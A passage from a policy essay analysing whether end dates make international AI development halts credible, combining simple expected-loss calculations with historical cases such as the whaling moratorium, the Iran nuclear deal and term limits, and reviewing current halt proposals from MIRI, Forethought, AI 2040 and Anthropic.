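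This problem is much smaller between equals. Pauly calls their bargains "mutually renegable", because each can punish the other for breaking its word. In a mutual halt between two great powers with similar capabilities, p and L may both stay high until the last day.

### Extending for good reasons

A power holder may also extend the halt because it honestly believes that restarting would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues want to hold off superintelligence "for as long as is necessary" to solve the critical problems of alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). A power holder with this view who had agreed to a five-year halt as a compromise would find it very hard to let the halt lapse with those problems unsolved.

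Suppose there is a 60% chance that the power holder's experts will judge AI safe by the end date. If they do, there is a 90% chance that the halt lapses on time. If they don't, there is a 10% chance that it lapses anyway, perhaps because the leaders feel bound by their promise. The total chance of release is

q = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

This is below the 0.64 that the baseline state needs, so the state resists, even though the power holder is quite trustworthy. Of the 42% chance of an extension, 36 percentage points come from cases where the experts still see a danger, and only six from cases where they think AI is safe but the power holder extends the halt anyway.

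Making the power holder more conscientious barely helps. If it always followed its experts, q would be 0.60, which is still too low for the baseline state to accept. That state would accept if the chance of a favourable safety judgement rose from 60% to about 68%, so faster progress on safety could help more than greater conscientiousness. It would also accept if the power holder promised to end the halt whatever the experts found and had a 90% chance of doing so, but keeping that promise would mean ending the halt even when the experts still saw a danger.

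Penalties are less effective against a power holder that reneges out of fear. The expected penalty of 40 in the one-year case deters a selfish power holder that would gain 20 by extending. But suppose a frightened power holder thinks a restart carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe, which it counts as a loss of 1,000. Its expected gain from extending is then 100, so it will accept the penalty and feel that it has done the right thing.

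The example may exaggerate the problem, because it treats every extension as permanent. A well-meant extension should end once the danger has passed. If the baseline state expects an extended halt to last ten years in total, its expected loss from accepting is about 59, and it accepts easily. With q at 0.58, it resists only if it expects an extended halt to last more than about 43 years. If it also loses a position worth 40, as in the acceptance calculation, that threshold falls to about ten and a half years. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, so neither figure is unrealistic.

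A restrained government that shares the power holder's fears might welcome an extension, but it would want to know whether those fears were genuine. The power holder could keep its experts' findings secret by arguing that they would help others build dangerous systems. With the probabilities above, an extension would be fairly good evidence of danger, since the experts would have found AI unsafe in 86% of the cases where the halt continued. If the power holder is selfish and extends the halt 80% of the time even when its experts think AI is safe, that figure falls to 43%. A sincere power holder and a selfish one would give the same speech about safety on the end date, so the restrained government might not know which it was dealing with.

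### How a halt can continue past its date

A power holder could renege openly by announcing that the cap will stay, but if the agreement allows no renewal, everyone can recognise this as a breach. A series of short extensions is harder to resist. Schelling would have called this a salami tactic, which he illustrated with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little further, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. A power holder that extends the halt 90 days at a time still takes some risk, because the other side may lose patience at an unexpected moment.

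A new emergency gives the power holder a better excuse for not keeping the date. In 2023 the United States agreed to release $6 billion of frozen Iranian oil revenue in return for five detained Americans. Iran freed them, but the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel before Iran could use the money. The United States then persuaded Qatar, which was holding the funds, to freeze them again. The crisis was real, but it was not about the detainees. At least one serious crisis is likely during a five-year AI halt, and a power holder that wanted an extension could wait for one near the end.

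The same limits can also continue under another law. Pauly calls demands "entangled" when a coercer uses the same punishment to enforce several of them. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa's leaders saw little point in giving up their nuclear weapons programme to escape sanctions, because they expected the sanctions to continue until they ended apartheid. Saddam Hussein reached a similar conclusion about Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, telling his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

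A state under an AI halt may already face chip export controls that its rivals adopted for military or human-rights reasons. The halt could end on time while those controls stay in place. The power holder might not see this as breaking its word, since it had never promised to lift them.

Finally, the halt can formally expire without giving anyone real freedom to restart. Schelling observed that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force when they can turn off the water and electricity and wait. President Truman used this kind of pressure in June 1945, when he told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew from the part of northern Italy it had occupied against Allied plans. The French withdrew. A power holder could similarly let the halt lapse and then, without forbidding anything, advise its cloud companies, chip suppliers and insurers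 not to do business with a newly freed competitor.

These quieter methods usually give the power holder less control than an open extension, but they can still serve it better. In the one-year case above, an open extension gains the power holder 20 but carries an expected penalty of 40, so it lets the halt lapse. Suppose keeping export controls in place gains it only 12 but has a 15% chance of provoking the same penalty of 50. The expected penalty is then 7.5, so the power holder keeps the controls. A restrained actor should therefore ask about every measure that could stop it from restarting, not only the one with the end date.

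### When preparing to restart provokes an extension

A known end date lets a restrained actor prepare, which is one of its main benefits. But those preparations also give the power holder a reason to extend the halt. In 2031 its inspectors would see new power stations, warehouses full of chips and teams of researchers returning from other work. Even if all of this were legal, it would let the restrained state catch up faster once the halt ended.

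In Gan's model, the danger to the leader grows during a pause even if everyone obeys the rules, because the follower keeps adding computing power and could catch up faster. Gan is concerned with cheating during the pause, but a leader deciding whether to end it might also worry about racing a rival that has gained computing power.

In the one-year case, the power holder lets the halt lapse because extending it would gain only 20 and carry an expected penalty of 40. If the follower's preparations for release raised that gain to 45, the power holder would extend the halt, even though the date and the penalty were unchanged.

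It could try to avoid this by preparing less, but that would harm it too. In the acceptance calculation, a state with a lost position of 40 breaks even when it puts the chance of release at about 0.90. Suppose that thorough preparation would let it recover its whole lost position after the restart, and had no other drawback. The state would still lose the position if the power holder extended the halt, so it would break even at about 0.72. A state that started at 0.90 would gain from preparing, even knowing that this made an extension more likely, as long as it lowered the chance of release by less than about 18 percentage points.

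Fear can speed up this process. Schelling noted that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike first. Similarly, a government that expects an extension has more reason to restart secretly in 2031, or at least to hide its chips from inspectors. If the power holder discovers this, it has evidence of bad faith and a stronger case for keeping the halt. If it only suspects this, it starts to see honest preparations as cover for dishonest ones.

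The power holder's own precautions can cause the same alarm. It might send extra inspectors in the final year, or draft an emergency extension in case it catches someone cheating. A restrained government that learned of the draft could easily think the extension had already been decided, and restart its own AI development earlier than planned.

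## How dated promises have fared: whaling, Iran, emergency rule and term limits

No AI halt has yet reached an end date, but governments have made dated promises about whales, uranium, emergency powers and their own time in office. For each case, this section reports whether the date helped win over the restrained side, whether the other side kept to it and, if not, what the restrained side did next. The cases are not a representative sample, and historians write more about broken promises than about ones that expired without incident, so the number of failures here is weak evidence of how often dates fail in general.

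### The whaling moratorium

In 1972 a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Supporters put similar proposals to the International Whaling Commission that year and in the next two, but all fell short of the required three-quarters majority, according to Greenpeace's *International Whaling Commission*. From 1979 many countries that had never hunted whales joined the Commission, and in 1982 it adopted a moratorium with no end date. The change in membership explains the different outcome better than the removal of the end date does.

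The moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions. It needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24, and undoing it requires the same majority. If the same 32 countries had voted again in 1990, the whaling states would have had to win over 17 of the 25 that had voted for the ban.

The moratorium promised the whaling states only a review in 1990, so the ban would stay unless members voted to change it. The promised review doesn't seem to have persuaded the countries it was meant to reassure, since Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union all voted against the moratorium. It may have swayed some undecided members. The whaling states did have some reason to expect whaling to resume, because the moratorium's wording implied that better science might allow catch limits above zero for some stocks, according to the International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'*.

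According to the same account, the ban was adopted because members could not agree on catch limits while the science was uncertain, and because they disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could settle only the scientific question. By the early 1990s the Commission's scientists had assessed several stocks and designed a formula for setting cautious limits from past catches and population estimates. It allowed no hunting of any stock below 54% of its original size. When the Commission declined to adopt the formula in 1993, Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, resigned in protest.

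The Commission accepted the formula a year later but didn't use it, because members wanted rules for inspectors and observers first. Talks on those rules broke down in 2006. Countries that opposed whaling on principle had little reason to finish the talks, since the ban continued while they lasted. A review of an AI halt could stall for the same reason if some members support the halt for safety and others because they dislike the technology or benefit from a rival's absence.

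The whaling states responded in different ways:

- Norway used a treaty rule that exempts any member that formally objects to a decision in time. It paused its commercial hunt in the late 1980s, resumed it in 1993 and has set its own quotas since. The United States threatened trade sanctions but did not impose them.
- Iceland's parliament decided by a single vote not to object. The country left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the ban. It promised not to hunt commercially before 2006, and resumed in October of that year.
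- Japan objected too, but it also had a large fishing fleet in American waters. In 1984 it agreed to stop commercial whaling by 1988 if Washington left its fishing rights alone. It withdrew its objection and began killing several hundred whales a year under an exemption for research. In 1988 the United States cut off its fishing rights anyway, because of the research hunt.

Japan spent the next 30 years trying to change the rule from inside. In 1989, a year before the review was due, the Commission refused Japan's request to let four coastal villages take 320 whales. Japan's delegate, Kazuo Shima, complained of the suffering the moratorium was causing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Protests Whale-Hunting Moratorium*. Japan's last major attempt, in 2018, received 27 votes in favor and 41 against, but needed 51 in favor to pass. Japan left the Commission and resumed commercial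 whaling in July 2019.

All three countries eventually hunted again, and none suffered much for it. The treaty gave them a legal way out, and hardly anyone thought whaling was worth a military confrontation. A state under an imposed AI halt could expect neither advantage, so Japan's position in 1988 is more relevant to it. Japan had given up its objection, could not lodge it again, and then lost what it had received in return.

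### The 2015 Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The most important limits covered enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons need about 90%. Unlike the whaling moratorium, which had no real end date, the deal had many.

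| Measure | Term | Due to end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN arms embargo | 5 years | October 2020 | Lapsed on time, returned in September 2025 |
| UN missile restrictions | 8 years | October 2023 | Lapsed on time, returned in September 2025 |
| UN power to restore sanctions | 10 years | October 2025 | Britain, France and Germany used it weeks before it expired |
| Cap on the number of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | 10 years | January 2026 | Iran dropped it in January 2020 |
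| Caps on enrichment (3.67%) and stockpile (300 kg) | 15 years | January 2031 | Iran exceeded both from July 2019 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | 20 years | January 2036 | Iran stopped it in February 2021 |

The end dates seem to have mattered for Iran's consent. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in June 2015 that Iran would not accept limits of ten or twelve years, and three weeks later his negotiators accepted limits of ten to fifteen. He would have found a permanent limit much harder to defend. The deal also promised that once it had run its full term, other countries would treat Iran's programme like that of any other state without nuclear weapons, so Iran could present the limits as a delay rather than a surrender. But Iran also badly wanted to sell its oil, and nobody knows whether it would have accepted longer limits for more money.

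The same dates turned the other side against the deal. Sanger and Pager report in *US proposes 20-year ban on Iran's nuclear enrichment* that these "sunsets" were at the core of Donald Trump's complaint. Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. At the time, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits, and none of the limits on enrichment had come close to expiring.

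A power holder can therefore break a dated bargain without extending its term. The United States withdrew sanctions relief while Iran was still bound, and the end dates gave Iran no protection against that. The other parties objected but could do little. European companies left Iran rather than lose access to the American market, and a channel that European governments built to keep trade going completed a single transaction.

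Iran kept to the limits for another year. From May 2019 it dropped them in steps, saying each time that it would return to them if it received the trade it was promised. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. This was a measured way to punish a breach, because each step put pressure on the Europeans without closing off a return to the deal. The steps didn't bring the United States back, and they left Iran with a stockpile that Israel and the United States later gave as a reason for bombing the country.

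One date did hold against a superpower's wishes. In August 2020 the United States asked the UN Security Council to extend the arms embargo on Iran, which was due to lapse that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. The embargo ended because it would lapse unless the Council extended it. Washington then threatened its own sanctions on anyone who sold Iran weapons, so the lapse helped Iran less than it appeared to. Similarly, the UN missile restrictions expired in October 2023, but Britain and the European Union, citing Iran's breaches, kept their own measures that they had been due to lift.

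The last date led to a crisis. The 2015 deal included a "snapback", which let a participant bring back the old UN sanctions by reporting a serious violation. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto such a vote. The snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany offered to postpone the expiry by up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its uranium and reopened talks with Washington. They had triggered the snapback on 28 August. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned a month after the trigger, three weeks before the power to restore them was due to expire.

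With no expiry date, the Europeans could have kept the threat in reserve while talks went on, but the deadline forced them to carry it out or lose the power to do so. Iran, Russia and China replied that the move was invalid and declared in October that the UN measures had expired on schedule. The Europeans thought they had enforced the agreement, but Iran thought they had broken it. A power holder whose authority over an AI halt was about to lapse might face the same choice, and might act in the final weeks on any evidence of cheating it had.

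### The length of a new halt

In 2026 the United States and Iran argued directly about how long a halt should last. At talks in Geneva on 26 February, Iran offered to stop enriching for several years and then resume on a scale tied to the reactors it planned to build, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Negotiations with Iran*. FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed any such compromise, warned that Iran would "wait out the clock" (FDD 2026). It mainly meant that Iran would wait until January 2029, when Trump leaves office and a successor might be less willing to use force. Two days after the talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

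After a ceasefire in April, American negotiators in Islamabad proposed that Iran halt uranium enrichment for 20 years. A source told Axios, in *U.S. asked Iran to freeze uranium enrichment for 20 years, sources say* (2026), that this was a minimum and came with many other restrictions. Iran offered up to five years. Sanger and Pager point out that even the American version would have let Iran say it had not permanently given up its right to make nuclear fuel. The end date partly worked as its supporters hope, because it let the two sides argue about the length of the halt instead of Iran's right to make fuel.

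The number of years still mattered a great deal. In the acceptance calculation, the baseline state would lose 100 by resisting, about 126 from a 20-year halt and 106 from a 15-year one. It would refuse both even if it were certain the halt would end on schedule, and the longest halt it could accept is just under 14 years. These figures show why two sides can agree to have an end date but fail to agree on how far away it should be, though they are not an estimate for Iran.

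In May Trump told reporters that 20 years was enough, but it had to be "a real 20 years" (Davenport and Rostampour 2026, *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*). He doubted that Iran would stay bound for the full term. By mid-June he was suggesting that 15 years would do, while Iran still wanted less (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). DW reported in June that the talks centred on a pause of around five years.

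The two governments signed a memorandum on 17 June that declared a permanent end to the fighting and gave them 60 days to settle the nuclear questions, or longer if both agreed. The US Treasury licensed Iranian oil sales only until 21 August. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, and full-scale fighting resumed in July.

By then the length of the halt was probably no longer Iran's main worry. Its leaders had been bombed twice during negotiations, in June 2025 and February 2026. Davenport and Rostampour cite reports that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, thought sending the enriched uranium abroad could leave Iran more exposed to future attacks. Each attack had made the next American threat easier to believe and the promise to stop harder to believe, which is the assurance dilemma in practice.

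In early November Iran sent Washington a new nuclear proposal through Qatar, but would discuss it only after the United States had met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). Two weeks later Iran's foreign minister asked for guarantees that Washington was serious and for an agreement that would rule out another war, but Trump called Iran's terms unacceptable, according to Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026). On 1 December Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement and would keep its naval blockade "as long as we need", according to Semblen's press digest *Trump and Araghchi comment on US-Iran deal* (2026).

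The American proposals set an end date for Iran's restraint but included none of the guarantees Iran wanted about what the United States might do to it in the meantime. A halt on AI would need both an end date and such guarantees, because a government that expects to be attacked during the halt has little use for a promise about when it ends.

The Iranian record may also make any future American promise about AI less credible. Pauly recommends that coercers "disentangle" their demands, so that a state that gives way on one issue escapes at least some punishment. The 2015 deal did this by trading nuclear limits for relief from nuclear sanctions and leaving most other disputes aside. When the United States left in 2018, it demanded that Iran also restrict its missiles and stop supporting armed groups abroad. If Washington offered China a five-year AI halt, Chinese officials could reasonably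 worry that it would make further demands in year three.

### Emergency rule

In the Roman Republic, a consul could appoint a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice, to deal with a particular emergency. The dictator could overrule nearly everyone, but he had to step down when the job was done or after six months at most. Romans used the office dozens of times over about three centuries, and hardly any dictator seems to have stayed past the limit. The early stories are partly legend, including that of Cincinnatus, who supposedly saved a trapped army and was back on his farm in about two weeks.

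The short term made it easier for Romans to give a dictator so much power, and they had ways to get it back. His soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home after the campaign. He also had to live afterwards among the senators and magistrates he had commanded, and he probably hoped for their support in later elections.

By the first century BC, the six-month limit on dictatorships was as clear as it had been in Cincinnatus's time, but control of the soldiers had shifted to generals, whom they relied on for pay and land. Sulla captured Rome with such an army in 82 BC and became dictator with no time limit. He rewrote the constitution and then resigned voluntarily, which suggests that a ruler with nobody to fear may still give up power, but at a time that suits him. Julius Caesar became dictator for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators murdered him within about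 two months, but this punishment did not restore the Republic.

Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is an emergency law that mostly did lapse. Parliament passed it in under a week in March 2020, and the House of Commons approved it without a formal vote. Most of its temporary powers, including the power to detain people who might be infectious, were to last two years. Members of Parliament from several parties wanted more frequent checks, and the government agreed to a vote every six months on whether to keep the powers. The dates probably helped such a broad law pass so quickly, although few politicians wanted to obstruct it that month.

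Ministers gave up some of the powers early, and most of the rest expired on schedule in March 2022. A few provisions, including some on remote court hearings, continued for up to six more months. But the government had little reason to break its promise. Ministers had issued most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, which has no end date and is still in force. By spring 2022 the government also wanted to move on from the pandemic.

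France found it harder to end the state of emergency that its government declared after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Parliament extended it six times. It ended in November 2017, just after a new law had made milder versions of several emergency powers, such as house searches and restrictions on suspects' movements, part of ordinary policing. A restrained actor would see that an AI halt could outlast its end date in the same two ways, through short extensions or a replacement law.

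### Presidents and soldiers

Presidential term limits give much broader evidence because many leaders have reached one. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) covers 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. At least a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay in office. None simply ignored the rules. About two-thirds of the attempts involved amending the constitution, and others relied on friendly courts, a new constitution, a loyal stand-in or a delayed election.

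About a third of the attempts to evade term limits failed, mostly because the public resisted. Courts seldom stopped them. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré tried in 2014 to change the constitution after 27 years in power. Protesters set fire to the parliament building on the day of the vote, and Compaoré fled the country. They were responding to his attempt to change the end date, a year before his term ran out. Such an attempt could therefore serve as a signal to act, as well as the date itself.

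If a third of the leaders tried to stay and two-thirds of those succeeded, about 22% outstayed their limit and 78% left on time. A restrained actor in the baseline state's position that took 78% as its estimate of q would accept a five-year halt, because it needs only 64%. If it also had a lost position worth 40, it would need 90% and would refuse. The 78% figure is a rough guide at best, because voters and party rivals can usually put pressure on a president more easily than a restrained state could on a distant power holder.

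Military governments face less domestic pressure, and Mali's twice used an end date to ease foreign pressure. After officers seized power in August 2020, the regional bloc ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali. It lifted the measures that October, after the new authorities had installed a civilian president and promised elections within 18 months. The soldiers removed that president in May 2021 and later said they might need up to five more years.

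ECOWAS imposed much harsher sanctions in January 2022, including a freeze on Mali's assets at the regional central bank. The government then promised to hand over power by March 2024, and the bloc lifted most of the sanctions in July 2022. In September 2023 the government postponed the presidential election, citing technical reasons, and the handover date passed without a vote. By then it had announced, together with the military governments of Burkina Faso and Niger, that it was leaving the bloc. In July 2025 the government gave its leader, Assimi Goïta, a five-year term that it could renew without an election.

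The second promise was very precise. ECOWAS lifted its main penalties almost two years before it could know whether Mali had kept its word, and by then Mali was leaving the bloc. Malian politicians had little power to respond. When parties protested about the missed date, the government suspended their activities, and it dissolved them in 2025.

### Who could punish a breach

| Promise | Who could punish a breach | Outcome |
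|---|---|---|
| Whaling review by 1990 | Whaling states, by opting out or leaving | Scientists assessed some stocks, but the ban stayed |
| American sanctions relief for Iran | Iran, at great risk to itself | The United States withdrew after less than three years |
| End of the UN arms embargo in 2020 | Russia and China could veto an extension | Ended on time |
| Six-month Roman dictatorship | Senate, magistrates and citizen soldiers | Kept until generals had their own armies |
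| Presidential term limits | Voters, protesters and party rivals | Most leaders left |
| Handover in Mali | Neighbouring states | Missed twice |
| Coronavirus Act 2020 | Parliament and voters | Mostly lapsed on time |

The dates held most often where the people who could punish a breach were close to the power holder and did not need its permission to act. Foreign governments were less able to enforce them. They could impose sanctions on Mali, but they tired of them, and Mali could leave the regional bloc. Other countries had enough leverage in Intelsat, where the United States gave up its majority partly because it needed their ground stations.

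The default also mattered. A minority could keep the whaling ban in place, while two states could ensure that the arms embargo ended. For a restrained actor with few allies, a default in its favour may matter more than a precise date.

This comparison can't prove that the threat of punishment made leaders keep their dates. The British government might have let its powers lapse even if nobody had been watching, and Sulla resigned when nobody could have forced him to. Leaders may also be more willing to promise a date where they expect to be held to it. The cases differ in so many other ways that choosing two or three different ones could change the pattern.

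No power holder in these cases had technology that left everyone else unable to hurt it, but one in an AI halt might. The widest gap in strength was between the United States and Iran, but Iran still stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. In May, after weeks of bombing earlier in the year, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran still had about 70% of its pre-war missile stockpile, according to a newspaper report cited by Davenport and Rostampour.

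## How current proposals for an AI halt would end

Few plans for slowing or stopping advanced AI set a date when restrained developers could resume work. The table compares how the restrictions would end under a 2023 open letter, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, and the measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026).

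| Proposal | Who would stop | When the restraint would end | Who could prolong it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Developers of systems beyond GPT-4 | After at least six months | The developers, or governments if they stepped in |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | All member states, and others under pressure | No date, but a review every three years | The United States or China |
| Forethought's draft treaty, January 2026 | Everyone outside a joint AGI project | Replacement due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | Unclear |
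| Plan A, July 2026 | The United States and China, then others | No date, but a shared ceiling rises in stages | The United States or China |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | Anthropic | After at least six weeks | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's research wait, November 2026 | Anthropic | 14 days after it trains each frontier model | Anthropic, by changing its own rule |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, November 2026 | American frontier developers | After 60 to 90 days for each model | A government agency |

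### At least six months

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to include every key developer and outsiders to be able to verify it. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

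The words "at least" made six months a minimum, so a developer could work out the earliest day it might restart, but not the latest. In the acceptance calculation, the baseline state loses about 5 from a six-month halt and 200 from a permanent one, and a minimum term allows either.

No leading laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company in July.

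Some people objected to the length. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. He wrote in Time magazine that a moratorium had to be "indefinite and worldwide". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, opposed even six months because he thought the pause would benefit China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that developers could not have done much useful safety research during a halt in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach them much about the dangers of later ones. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the value of a six-month halt depends on when it happens.

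### Unlimited duration

Scher and colleagues at MIRI decided against relying on a short pause. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Article XV of their draft therefore gives the agreement unlimited duration.

Current proposals for an AI halt leave open the exact conditions for lifting it. Suggested conditions include a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project that the whole world can monitor. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or concentrated power before lifting the halt.

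Each extra condition gives a power holder another reason to continue the halt. If there are four conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met by a given year, the chance that all four are met by then is 41%. A fifth condition with the same odds would cut it to 33%. A restrained actor could therefore find the whole list alarming even if it thought each condition reasonable.

Article XIV provides for a review conference three years after the agreement takes effect and every three years after that. All members can attend, but only the Executive Council can amend the agreement, and it must do so unanimously. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could keep the halt in place. A middle-sized state could recommend an amendment, but the Council could ignore it.

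The halt could also become stricter. On past trends, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years, a developer could match today's systems with less than half a percent of the computing power. Scher and colleagues would restrict research to slow this trend, and would let a technical body change the caps unless the Council vetoed the change. A state that signed would therefore not know how long the halt would last or how strict it would become.

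A member would gain little by leaving. It could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would have to give 12 months' notice rather than that convention's 90 days. During those months it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, other states could still sabotage or bomb its AI facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. Japan left the whaling commission and resumed hunting, but a state that left this agreement would still be subject to the halt and would lack the AI infrastructure that members may keep.

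Scher and colleagues include these barriers because one country's departure could set off a race. They offer some assurances about the use of force. A state that attacked another's AI facilities would have to publish its conditions for stopping, and stop once the threat was gone. It could not use the attack to annex territory or change the other state's government. These promises address a restrained state's fear of further demands, which an end date alone would not. But the Executive Council would review each attack, and a small state might doubt that the Council would rule against one of its two members.

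### The date in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The deal itself does not set that date. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that superintelligence arrives soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow". He writes that he would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AI systems advised it to be sure of safety.

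The deal caps how capable AI systems may be. Both countries raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount, then hold it in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans while they work on alignment. A restrained actor would thus recover some freedom early on and could check along the way whether the power holders were keeping their promise, which a single end date would not allow. The early increases would be weaker evidence of whether the power holders would keep their promise at the step to superintelligence, where they would have the most to lose.

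The scenario is less clear about how the two governments would agree on each rise. In one scene, American regulators want to ban a new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to avoid settling disputes this way, and that few would accept the plan without a procedure for settling them. One of the scenario's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that even case-by-case bargaining would be better than the present situation.

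Alexander worries more that the deal would end too soon. He notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and that the Iran deal lasted barely two years before the United States left. He also expects one side or the other to hide perhaps 1.5% of its chips, which could produce a dangerous system after just over a decade. He therefore wants the two countries to finish the work within a decade or two.

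Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's writers estimate a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, a deal signed in 2029 would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving intact until 2040.

A fragile halt may be easier to accept than a durable one. Suppose the baseline state thinks nobody will ever choose to end a halt, but expects it to break down at the rate those authors estimate. Its expected loss from accepting is about 87, compared with 100 if it resisted and 200 if it accepted a halt that was certain to last forever. It would therefore accept without an end date. If it also lost a position worth 40 by accepting, its expected loss would be about 127 and it would refuse. This would be little comfort to a state that feared AI,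 because a breakdown would let every developer start racing at once.

### MacAskill's deadline

William MacAskill's draft treaty, which Forethought published as work in progress, comes closest to a fixed end date among these international plans. It would set up a project, led by the United States and eight allies, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Other developers would have to stay below a cap. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and non-member countries that ignored the cap would be shut out of AI-related trade.

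The halt is therefore one-sided, but the draft would compensate restrained countries with a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models, and promises that nobody will use AI to violate their sovereignty.

The treaty is interim. Its members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2030, they would have until 2035. If it arrived in 2042, or not at all, they would have until 2045.

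The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when a system had reached that point. A country that liked the interim terms might press the committee to say that AGI had not arrived. In the 2030 example, the 2045 limit means that a false denial could delay the deadline by ten years at most.

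The deadline requires the members to agree on a replacement, but the draft has no rule for what happens if they cannot. The interim terms might continue, as Intelsat's did when its members missed their target. The cap might instead lapse, leaving every country free to train what it liked. Members might also disagree about which of these had happened, as Iran and the European governments did over UN sanctions in 2025. General treaty law gives some support to continuation, since a treaty normally ends only under its own terms or with its members' consent.

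If the interim terms continued, the United States would have little reason to hurry. It would hold 52% of the project's equity, which determines votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% is for countries that respect the cap, and the remaining 23% is for sale. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the vote. If a replacement needed the same majority, the United States could block any it disliked. With all eight other founders on its side, it would have 67%, just enough to pass one.

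Companies may buy some of the shares on sale but cannot vote with them. If they bought the whole 23%, and the project excluded those shares from the vote count, the American share would rise to 67.5%, enough for the United States to write the replacement alone. MacAskill's summary of the plan guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but his treaty text omits that requirement.

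The deadline also comes late for the countries that most need reassurance. A government that fears someone else will build AGI first would have to wait until that had happened before the five years started. By then the project might have built superintelligence, and the government might have nothing left to bargain with. Its reassurance would have to come mostly from the promises about sovereignty and shared wealth.

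### Anthropic's waits

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants developers to slow down instead. His company's own measures are small, but the terms for ending them are unusually specific.

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the delay will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic will therefore decide in January whether the delay ends.

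Anthropic is restraining itself, so it doesn't need an assurance that the delay will end. Outsiders worry instead that the delay may not be real. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake delay. A minimum term is useful to people who want a developer to stop, but a developer stopped by someone else would want a maximum.

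Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although other news may have contributed. A delay of a few weeks is a poor test of how investors would react to a halt of several years.

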